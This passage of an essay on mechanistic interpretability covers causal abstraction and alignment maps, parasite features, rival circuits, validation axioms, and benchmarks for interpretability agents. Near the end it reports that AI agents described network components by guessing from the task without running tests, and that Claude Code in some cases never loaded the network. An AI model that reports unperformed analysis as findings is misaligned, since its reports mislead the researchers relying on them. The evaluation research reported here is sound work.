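- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *any* algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. Roughly, because no two inputs share the same activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations. And because some activations lead to each answer, the map can translate every swapped combination into activations that give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map itself carries out the algorithm attributed to the network.

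The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training would find the map or that it would work on new inputs. So they also ran experiments with a reversible neural network as the map.

With rotations, the match between the pair-comparison network and the usual algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were no longer easy to find there. With the flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent discovery about where the network stores a variable had depended on the choice of map. The most flexible map also achieved more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, which could not do the task.

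In the language model experiments, the variable for the name task was the order in which the names appeared. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly even when the weights were random. The largest of these models began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate both before and after that. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

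The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these random networks. The most likely explanation is that an untrained network keeps the names in a sentence in scrambled form, and the trained map unscrambles them and does the task itself, as a probe sometimes does.

The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. On the pair-comparison task, no map did better than about 50% with the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists for the trained network. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small. In practice, a flexible search can't yet match every network to every algorithm, but it can match some networks to algorithms they certainly don't follow.

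### The rock that runs every program

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this problem against the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, C while a rock warms in the sun from 10 to 13 degrees. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to A, 11 to B and 13 to C, the rock counts as having run the program. This is called a *triviality argument* because, if the idea were right, almost everything would run almost every program.

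A common reply is to require more than a matching sequence. David Chalmers, for example, required that the system have parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with the right causal relations among them. The rock fails this test because changing one part of it would not produce the result that the program would give after the corresponding change.

Causal abstraction makes this demand precise, which is why the 2025 theorem is troubling. Geiger and colleagues, whose paper introduced the pair-comparison network, describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. A network can pass every swap that the rock would fail, yet the mapping may still perform most of the computation attributed to the network.

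### A neuron that does nothing

The theorem does not apply when the search is restricted to linear maps, which include rotations, but the problem remains. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a thought experiment.

Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". In one of its layers, some direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We add a neuron to that layer whose activation is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model writes exactly what the old one did.

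The model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Someone now wrongly proposes that it chooses the verb by the subject's gender, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". A search could still seem to confirm this. To see how, suppose that the activation's value along the number direction is −1 for both subjects, and that the model writes a plural verb when this value is above zero.

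| State | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman …" | +1 | −1 | is |
| "The man …", gender neuron copied from "The woman …" | +1 | −1 | is |
| "The man …", number direction copied from "The woman …" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The man …", after the swap with a suitable linear map | +1 | +1 | are |

Copying the value along either direction alone never changes the verb. But a linear map can take a difference along one direction and add it along another. The two sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron. If the map adds that 2 to both coordinates, the state for "the man" moves to (1, 1) and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, but only the map connects gender to the verb.

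A rotation has less freedom because it has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction lies halfway between the other two, a swap moves the state by half the difference along each. Here that is 1, which takes the state to (0, 0), on the boundary. But if the gender neuron ranged from −3 to +3, the swap would move the state by 3, from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would be plural. A rotation is therefore less likely to produce the role it reports, but it still can.

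Sutter and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for a combination of a direction that separates the inputs and a direction that steers the output, when the network itself doesn't connect them. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if both directions exist and aren't parallel, and the inputs within each class lie close enough together. The last condition ensures that a swap large enough to flip the verb between classes doesn't also flip it within a class. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The two classes must be further apart, because a rotation can't amplify the difference between them.

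### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Real models contain many directions that separate inputs, even though nobody has added neurons that do nothing. To test whether these directions are enough for a search to produce the role it reports, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and a swap copies one of those two coordinates.

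For the agreement task, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The subjects were all singular, so a competent model should prefer a singular verb throughout. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the target verb form. In Pythia-1B, the new maps had strong effects in many layers. Sutter and colleagues also tested two other models, whose best layers gave these scores:

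| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (about 8 times the odds) | 2.83 (about 17 times) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 (about 13 times) | 2.46 (about 12 times) |

The score for actual number agreement in Pythia-1B was 4.3, or about 74 times the odds. The parasitic effects are smaller, but any of them would look like a finding if the hypothesis were less absurd. The GPT-2 Medium result is a particular problem for anyone who relies on rotations, though Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations there found parasites.

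The addition experiment concerns a hypothesis that researchers do take seriously. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do so by representing whether there is a one to carry, as there is in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If a direction in the model's activations holds this information, copying the value along that direction from the second sum into the first should change the first sum's answer from 91 to 81.

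Rotations had failed to find such a direction. The slightly more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000, succeeded in many layers. Sutter and colleagues then ran three analyses of layer 20, where the map worked best.

They moved the activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. They also removed the plane, which lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't need this plane to add, although self-repair could be hiding some of the damage.

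In their last and most persuasive check, they trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. No sensible method of addition works like that, yet each map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses the direction to carry. The map for 10 could still have found a direction the model uses to carry, since each amount had its own map.

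Testing on new words doesn't necessarily reveal a parasite either. In another experiment, the maps made the *topic* of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. The test used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, and swaps still made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The flexible maps of 2025 had failed on new names, but linear maps can pass a test with new words because the directions that a parasite joins may apply to those words as well.

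### An earlier illusion and a reply

Three years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a closely related problem. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that just repeats its input:

```
h = (x, 0, x)          output = 2·h₂ + h₃
```

An input of 3 gives the state (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Copying h₃ from a run on 7 changes the output to 7, because h₃ carries the number. Suppose we instead copy the coordinate along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 on h₁ and do not differ on h₂, so the swap adds 2 to both units. The state becomes (5, 2, 3), and the output is again 7. This swap has the same effect on the output as copying h₃, even though the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is zero on every input.

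Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used DAS to search the ordinary neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, for a direction that carries the order of the names. Copying the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying all the neurons in that layer increased it by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. In the residual stream, where they had good reason to expect the information, the learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after they dropped the corresponding part.

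Wu and colleagues objected in 2024 that, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, there is nothing inherently wrong with a direction that lies partly in a subspace with no effect on later layers. A network's real representations need not be at right angles to that subspace, so an intervention on a real feature may well also change activations within it.

The three-unit network gives this reply some support. Its hidden space can be split into three directions: one along h₃, one halfway between h₁ and h₂, and one at right angles to both. For an input of x, these contribute x, x and −x to the output. The arithmetic doesn't make h₃ the real carrier and the halfway direction a fake, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange their roles. They answer that a real model is different because the rotation would have to mix the activations of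 separate components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream. Their answer is fair for GPT-2's layer 8, where outside evidence already made the learned direction suspicious.

Parasite features are harder to defend in this way. Later layers may use the direction that separates the inputs for some other purpose, and the steering direction may be active when the network runs normally. The objection is that the two directions are unrelated.

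### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's layer 8, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer of neurons that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen and use it to measure what the training adds. If we split a state into directions at right angles, the effects of copying each one add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole only if copying the rest moves the answer the opposite way, as copying the third direction does in the three-unit network.

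How far one direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the way the input changes the state and the direction that the output reads. If all the inputs share one such reading direction, then approximately

```
largest effect of one direction  =  ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)  ×  effect of the whole state
```

At 0 degrees, the best single direction has the same effect as the whole state. At 45 degrees it has 1.21 times the effect, and at 79 degrees about 3.1 times. The usual training objective in DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it pushes the learned direction towards the best one.

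Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by having models judge whether movie reviews were favourable. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned just before the output with the usual objective moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess. Since only the objective had changed, most of the excess came from how the direction was trained.

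Copying the whole state is a useful reference because it involves no training. It would reveal the problem in the gender example, since copying everything from "The woman …" into "The man …" leaves the verb singular. It helps less with addition, because copying the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should produce 29, while the hypothesis about carrying predicts 81, so the two effects aren't comparable. A larger effect than copying the whole state also doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence that the model uses that direction.

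### Cheap implementation

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may easily count as implementing an algorithm. They defend causal abstraction by separating the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that this explains what the network does.

They give the example of a circuit that solves the pair-comparison task in an unusual way. One part registers whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part registers whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. Under a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the familiar algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But the interventions are clumsy. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair differed, we have to fix the value of the first part and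 also rebuild the other so that it depends only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation because the map specifies what to change in the circuit to get the effect of any change in the algorithm. But they don't conclude that the algorithm is a good explanation of how the circuit works. That depends on what we want to know, and especially on whether the algorithm helps us predict behaviour on new inputs.

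This defence is coherent, and it conflicts with the 2025 theorem less than it first seems to. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without assumptions about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues agree that it isn't enough for explanation, but still want to use the word "implements". However, readers will take a role label as a stronger claim. Someone who reads that a direction "carries the one" will assume that the model uses it when adding, not merely that some map lets a researcher control the answer through it.

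### Which checks help

Restricting the search to rotations rules out the most extreme cases, and it kept the search from finding a carry direction in Llama. But a restricted search can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear form. A restriction is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to think the network encodes the variable in that form. The GPT-2 Medium result also suggests that even rotations can sometimes give a false role a fairly good score.

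Running the same search on an untrained network tests whether the map can do the task by itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues included this baseline in the paper that introduced DAS. Rotations could not raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but they could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen input numbers. The untrained network should therefore be the same size as the trained one. This baseline is probably less useful for detecting parasites. A parasite needs a direction that controls something specific in the output, such as the number of a verb, and an untrained model may have none, in which case the baseline would be low and the parasite would look genuine.

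A better control for parasites is to search the *trained* network for a role that it can't have. One such control is to search for a carry that changes the answer by 3, which takes no more compute than the original search. If the false role scores as well as the proposed one, the score is weak evidence for either.

Researchers can also test separately what sets a feature and what the feature affects. In the gender example, they would record the number direction in ordinary runs and find that it doesn't depend on gender. They would then change only the gender neuron and find that the verb stays the same. A real feature should pass both tests along the *same* direction. Number agreement in Pythia-1B passed both. Sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions of the plane that produced singular and plural verbs, so the same direction separated the sentences and steered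 the verb.

These separate tests are the most informative of the checks because they don't rely on a map trained to connect the two ends. They still require judgement because, as Sutter and colleagues admit, it is hard to define when two directions operate independently in a network. The researchers suggest that two directions should generally count as independent if they concern unrelated things, like gender and number, or if moving along one doesn't change where the other begins to affect the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but the rules of arithmetic relate carrying to the tens digit, so the case against the carry direction has to rest on the second condition and on the false roles.

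The failure in layer 20 could also have occurred because Llama used the carry in an earlier layer, leaving a trace that no longer affects the answer, or because it encodes the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate. The experiments are evidence against the direction that the search found, but they don't show that Llama adds without carrying.

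## Judging whether the finished explanation is informative

A role claim can be true and still explain very little, like the claim that two units make the pair-comparison network judge relations. Cummins's three measures of interest are a good starting point for deciding how much a true claim explains: how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity being explained, how different in kind they are from it, and how much depends on the parts' arrangement.

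### Applying the criteria to three claims

Two of the claims are familiar. One is that the pair-comparison network checks each pair and compares the results. The other is that the induction circuit completes A B … A with B by copying token identities forward and then matching them. For contrast, suppose ablating a head lowers a chatbot's share of honest answers from 90% to 60%, and researchers name the head the "honesty head" while knowing nothing else about it.

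| Claim | Are the parts' capacities simpler? | Are they different in kind? | Does the arrangement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-comparison network | Yes. Each check involves two inputs, not four. | No. Judgements of sameness explain a judgement of sameness. | Somewhat. Two checks feed a third. |
| Induction circuit | Yes. Neither head completes the pattern alone. | Mostly. Moving and matching tokens explains a prediction. | Yes. The copying head has to come first. |
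| Honesty head | No | No | No. The claim mentions only one part. |

Explaining honesty by an "honesty head" is less informative than Cummins's example of circulatory noise, which is at least analyzed into smaller noises. But the same head could be part of a good explanation if it were described better. Suppose it compares the user's assertion with a fact retrieved by earlier layers, and lowers the assertion's score when the two conflict. The ablation result would be the same, but we could now predict when the model would contradict a user and when it would give in.

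The pair-comparison network is harder to judge. Its parts are simpler than the whole but of the same type, and their arrangement matters less than it seems to. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the two pairs stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal) exactly when the number of ones is even. A network that compared x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would therefore give the same sixteen answers. The choice of pairs makes a difference only for a wider range of numbers, so how much the organisation matters depends on which inputs the researcher included when stating the capacity.

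Whether the explanation counts as informative also depends on where the analysis stops. One level down, the units subtract one input from another and replace negative results with zero. An analysis at this level does better on difference in kind, because subtracting isn't a kind of judging, and it relies more on how the units are arranged. But it applies only to networks with weights like these, while the three-step account covers many others. Cummins doesn't say how to weigh one criterion against another, so his criteria don't determine which analysis is better.

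The criteria also cannot distinguish false explanations from true ones. I made up the story about the honesty head comparing assertions with facts, and it still scores well. The criteria are useful only for claims that have already passed tests like those in the previous sections.

### Many accounts of one tiny network

Several analyses of the same network may pass the same tests. To find out how many, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was 1.

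The researchers first tested every possible circuit in the network and kept the 85 that gave the right answers when run alone. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations and led to the right answer. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

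A network with three hidden neurons shows where such numbers come from:

```
p = A + B        q = A + B        r = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = ½p + ½q − 2r        (above 0.25 means "exactly one input is 1")
```

The outputs for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Without q they are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still gives the right answers. The same is true without p. So if we remove only whole neurons, there are three perfect circuits: all three neurons, p with r, and q with r.

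We can now read the neurons as gates. The activation of r is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so r is AND. The activation of p is 0, 1, 1 or 2 across the four possible inputs, so p is OR if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and AND if we set it between 1 and 2. We have the same choice for q. For the gates to determine the answer, at least one of p and q must be OR, which leaves three readings of the full network and one reading of each smaller circuit. This gives us five accounts of the three neurons, and they disagree about whether q is OR, is AND, or plays no part.

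The number of rival accounts grows quickly as networks get wider. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Large language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer rival accounts per neuron than these networks, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger models. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

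Some of these rival readings come from the vocabulary. In the example, p and q hold the *number* of inputs that are 1, which is neither OR nor AND. The readings compete because we described a quantity with three values as a gate with two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's actual activations. This standard would rule out the gates here and favour the count. It would also favour an account that includes both p and q, because the intact network uses both.

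### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, mainly on the task of choosing the right name. They required each circuit to do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. (Random selections of those sizes would share about 46.)

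Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. That seems too strong, because 20 random selections would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections alone selected the right name more than 90% of the time.

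Pruning these 11 further left a circuit of three connections, which was right 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first layer of ordinary neurons, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of the right name in the intact model.

Cutting all the other connections probably removes the information that the head uses to decide where to attend. The head would then attend equally to every earlier token and lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name has occurred. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" would fall further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the three connections do the task by a procedure that the intact model doesn't use. A circuit's success in isolation shows that its connections *can*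 do the task, but it is weaker evidence about how the intact model does it.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none is essential on its own, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, but it found good circuits for each order of the names separately. Whether these connections are necessary therefore depends on whether we count the two orders as one capacity or two.

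A stricter standard also reduces the disagreement. With a different search method, circuits from different random starts shared as little as 6.4% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, but at least 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues think the extra requirement makes the circuits look more stable than they are. It's equally possible that the looser requirement admits circuits that don't reflect how the model works.

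They argue on theoretical grounds that components' contributions to the output add up, so many different selections of components can reach the same total. Suppose ten components each raise the right name's lead by 1, and the model answers correctly whenever the lead is above 2.5. Any three components are then enough, which gives 120 smallest circuits, many of them with no component in common. A sensible researcher would report that ten components each add 1, rather than choose one of the 120 circuits. Chen and colleagues similarly regard the circuits that researchers find as meaningful and causally relevant, but not as *the* mechanism for a task.

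### When two interpretations count as the same

Before we can count rival interpretations, we need to know when two of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them compare two models without first working out what either is doing.

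Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, on the assumption that the interpretation stays the same. It then checks whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. Two sets of states count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. Each round makes two such comparisons, one for each model, and the score after *n* rounds is

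```
congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |
```

where *s* is the number of comparisons in which the model was closer to its own variant. Over 100 rounds, a model that can't be told apart from its rival should be closer to its own variant in about 100 of the 200 comparisons, for a score of 1. If the variant is closer all 200 times, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the name task, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, and pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier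 studies that found different circuits in the two families.

The results on hand-written algorithms are convincing because the right answer was known in advance. For the language models, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier researchers had left out of the name circuit. If many circuits can do the task, some of those components may contribute to it after all, and the variants might not share an interpretation. Readers also can't tell from a high score what the shared interpretation is, so the score can't replace a description of the parts.

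### Does having rivals make a role empty?

For Cummins, a part has a function only relative to an analysis, so the same neuron may be an OR gate under some adequate analyses and an AND gate under others. Calling it an OR gate then seems to reflect the researcher's choice of analysis more than the neuron itself. One might therefore suspect that a role is uninformative whenever another role fits equally well. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps raises the same suspicion, because we learn almost nothing about a network by assigning it a role that we could have assigned to almost any other.

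The opposite view is that a claim can be relative to an analysis and still be substantial. The heart's function of pumping is relative to an analysis of circulation, but hearts do pump, and an analysis on which they filter blood would be false. Analyses that pick out different parts can both be true, as with Cummins's two kidneys. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions. They add that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a network.

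I think the answer depends on how the analyses differ. If they choose different components that all do the same thing, the role is not empty, and the researcher can write "a name mover", as with the duplicate carry parts. If they say the same component performs incompatible operations, and no test distinguishes between the analyses, she should claim only what they have in common. For p and q in the three-neuron network, that would be an activation that rises with the number of ones. Often, though, a further test will show which analysis is right.

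### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

One such test is to try inputs outside the original set. "Check each pair and compare the results" and the rival explanation "add up the inputs and see whether the total is even" give the same answers on all sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones. On (2, 2, 3, 1), the total is 8, so the rival predicts "same relation". The pair-comparison network outputs 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means "not the same relation", as the three-step account predicts.

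Geiger and colleagues make prediction of this sort central to their view of explanation. They say it would be hard to ask for more than a map that lets us control the system through the algorithm if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of behaviours of one system at one time. But we almost always see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere or after further training, and the task itself usually has vague boundaries. A good explanation should therefore describe the system's competence compactly, in a way that helps us predict what it will do in new circumstances.

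Their example is a child who can judge relations between pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". If she fails, the original test didn't measure the general ability. The prediction holds only if the way she carries out the algorithm lets her apply the same steps to new objects. The unusual circuit computes its final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it registers whether the second pair matches, so it has no step that could use a comparison of the arrows instead, even though the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm under some mapping.

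The main evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has computed the key variables of a known mechanism, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both did well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they outperformed methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a model that can say whether a price lies between two amounts in dollars gets the same question in Turkish lira.

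This result supports causal analysis because the predictions are about what the model does when nobody interferes with it. A parasite feature can pass tests in which researchers swap activations, even with new words, but it has no comparable advantage in predicting the model's ordinary answers.

Successful prediction still isn't enough for explanation, as the tide tables showed. Predictions are better evidence for an explanation when they follow from an independent description, as the "Mrs Dursley" mistake followed from the account of the induction circuit.

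### Axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out formal conditions that an interpretation should meet. They treat the interpretation as a program with as many steps as the researcher has divided the network into. For each step, the researcher supplies one function that translates activations into the program's values and another that translates them back. Four axioms then limit how often the program and the network may disagree:

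| | Compare the internal states | Compare the final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | *Component equivalence* | *Component replaceability* |
| All the steps so far | *Prefix equivalence* | *Prefix replaceability* |

To test equivalence, researchers translate the network's state and check whether it matches the program's. To test replaceability, they use the program to carry out the step, translate the result back into activations, run the rest of the network, and check whether the answer is the same. They test sequences of steps as well as single steps because errors can accumulate. If ten steps each fail independently on 5% of inputs, at least one step will fail on about 40% of inputs.

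On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), where the pair-comparison network fails, the program's first step satisfies the equivalence axiom but not the replaceability axiom. The step gives "both pairs differ", and the activations of a₁ to a₄ agree. But when "both pairs differ" is translated back into activations, using 1 for any difference, the rest of the network answers "same relation", whereas the intact network answered "not the same relation". The description of the first layer is true but omits the size of the differences, which the later layers use.

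Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. In their interpretation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then test different ways of making the variables true or false. If any of these neurons is active, the model answers that the formula can be true. They described the neurons in two ways, and these were the upper bounds on the error:

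| Description of the neurons | Wrong about at least one neuron | Wrong about the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists of assignments that activate each neuron | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simple lists predicted the model's answers better even though they described its neurons worse. A researcher who compared only the final answers would have preferred the less accurate account of the mechanism.

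The results still depend on how researchers translate between activations and values. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing interpretation of a second network, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The interpretation passed almost perfectly when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, one step failed on essentially every input.

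The axioms also don't distinguish an informative interpretation from an empty one. The researcher chooses the steps they apply to, so she could treat the whole transformer as a single step and offer the one-line program "say whether the formula can be true". Because the model is right 99.76% of the time, this program would satisfy all four axioms with very little error, even though it only restates the capacity being explained. Palumbo and colleagues usually divide a network into its layers or blocks, and they say that judging whether a program is interpretable is subjective and depends on the subject matter. Cummins's criteria therefore complement the axioms, which test accuracy, by testing whether an analysis is informative.

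### Grading role descriptions written by AI agents

AI agents now write role descriptions too, by forming hypotheses about a component, running experiments on it and reporting what it does. The obvious way to grade these descriptions is to compare them with published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this on six circuits from earlier research, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. A second model judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent seemed to do fairly well at first, but a closer look cast doubt on that result.

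Some of the published labels were doubtful. Earlier work had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

The agent could also have learned the answers in training. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. For a less famous circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. To test how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues blended the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell clearly once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory can't account for all of the agent's performance. Below that level performance barely changed, either because the agent was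 recalling the answers or because it could still detect the pattern in the blended results.

Agreement with a published label is also easy to get by chance when there are few labels. One of the six circuits had only two groups of components, so a judge choosing at random would match half the descriptions correctly. Only the final description counts, so an agent gets no credit for a well-designed experiment. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own scored about as well as the full agent.

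As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. They used this measure to score groupings of heads from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that heads resemble others in their own group more than those in other groups. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random ones. The method needs no published labels and detects some real structure, but it can't identify the role that the heads in a group share.

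In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid doubtful labels by using networks whose parts have known roles. Their benchmark contains 84 small transformers that other researchers built from short programs and then retrained to have more natural weights. Agents have to describe 163 components. Agents using four models from around early 2026 chose the correct role type, out of five general types, for 67% to 79% of components. Their written descriptions scored lower, from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

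Checking explanations against known roles doesn't rule out guessing, because the agents also see examples of what the whole network does. If a network reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", one can guess that some part detects "x" and another takes an average. When Khan and colleagues let agents skip the experiments that test their hypotheses, accuracy in describing the whole task fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same model but followed no set procedure. The two were equally accurate about the task, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network.

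A description guessed from the task may be correct, but the guess isn't evidence that the component does what the description says. High scores on the benchmark also didn't guarantee success elsewhere. Khan and colleagues tried three of the models on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight. Gemini often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. A better benchmark would grade the experiment as well as the description, and would include some components whose real role differs from the one the task suggests.

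### A form for stating a role claim

Readers can judge descriptions more easily if each one comes with the same kinds of information, whether a person or an agent writes it. The form below has seven entries, filled in for the induction circuit with results from Olsson and colleagues. For the honesty head, the entries for the independent description and the derivation would be blank.

| Entry | Induction circuit |
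|---|---|
| **System** | Small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no ordinary neurons |
| **Inputs** | Strings of random tokens that contain a repeated sequence |
| **Capacity** | Raising the score of the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token |
| **Independent description** | A head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward. A head in the second layer attends to positions where the copied identity matches the current token, and raises the score of the token at those positions. |
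| **Derivation of the capacity** | In A B … A, the position of B carries the identity of A. At the second A, the later head finds that match, attends to B and raises B's score. |
| **Tests passed** | On repeated random tokens, the later heads attend to the predicted position and raise the predicted score. Such heads never formed in ordinary one-layer models, as we would expect if the mechanism needs two layers. Ablations in small models also linked these heads to in-context learning, a broader capacity. |
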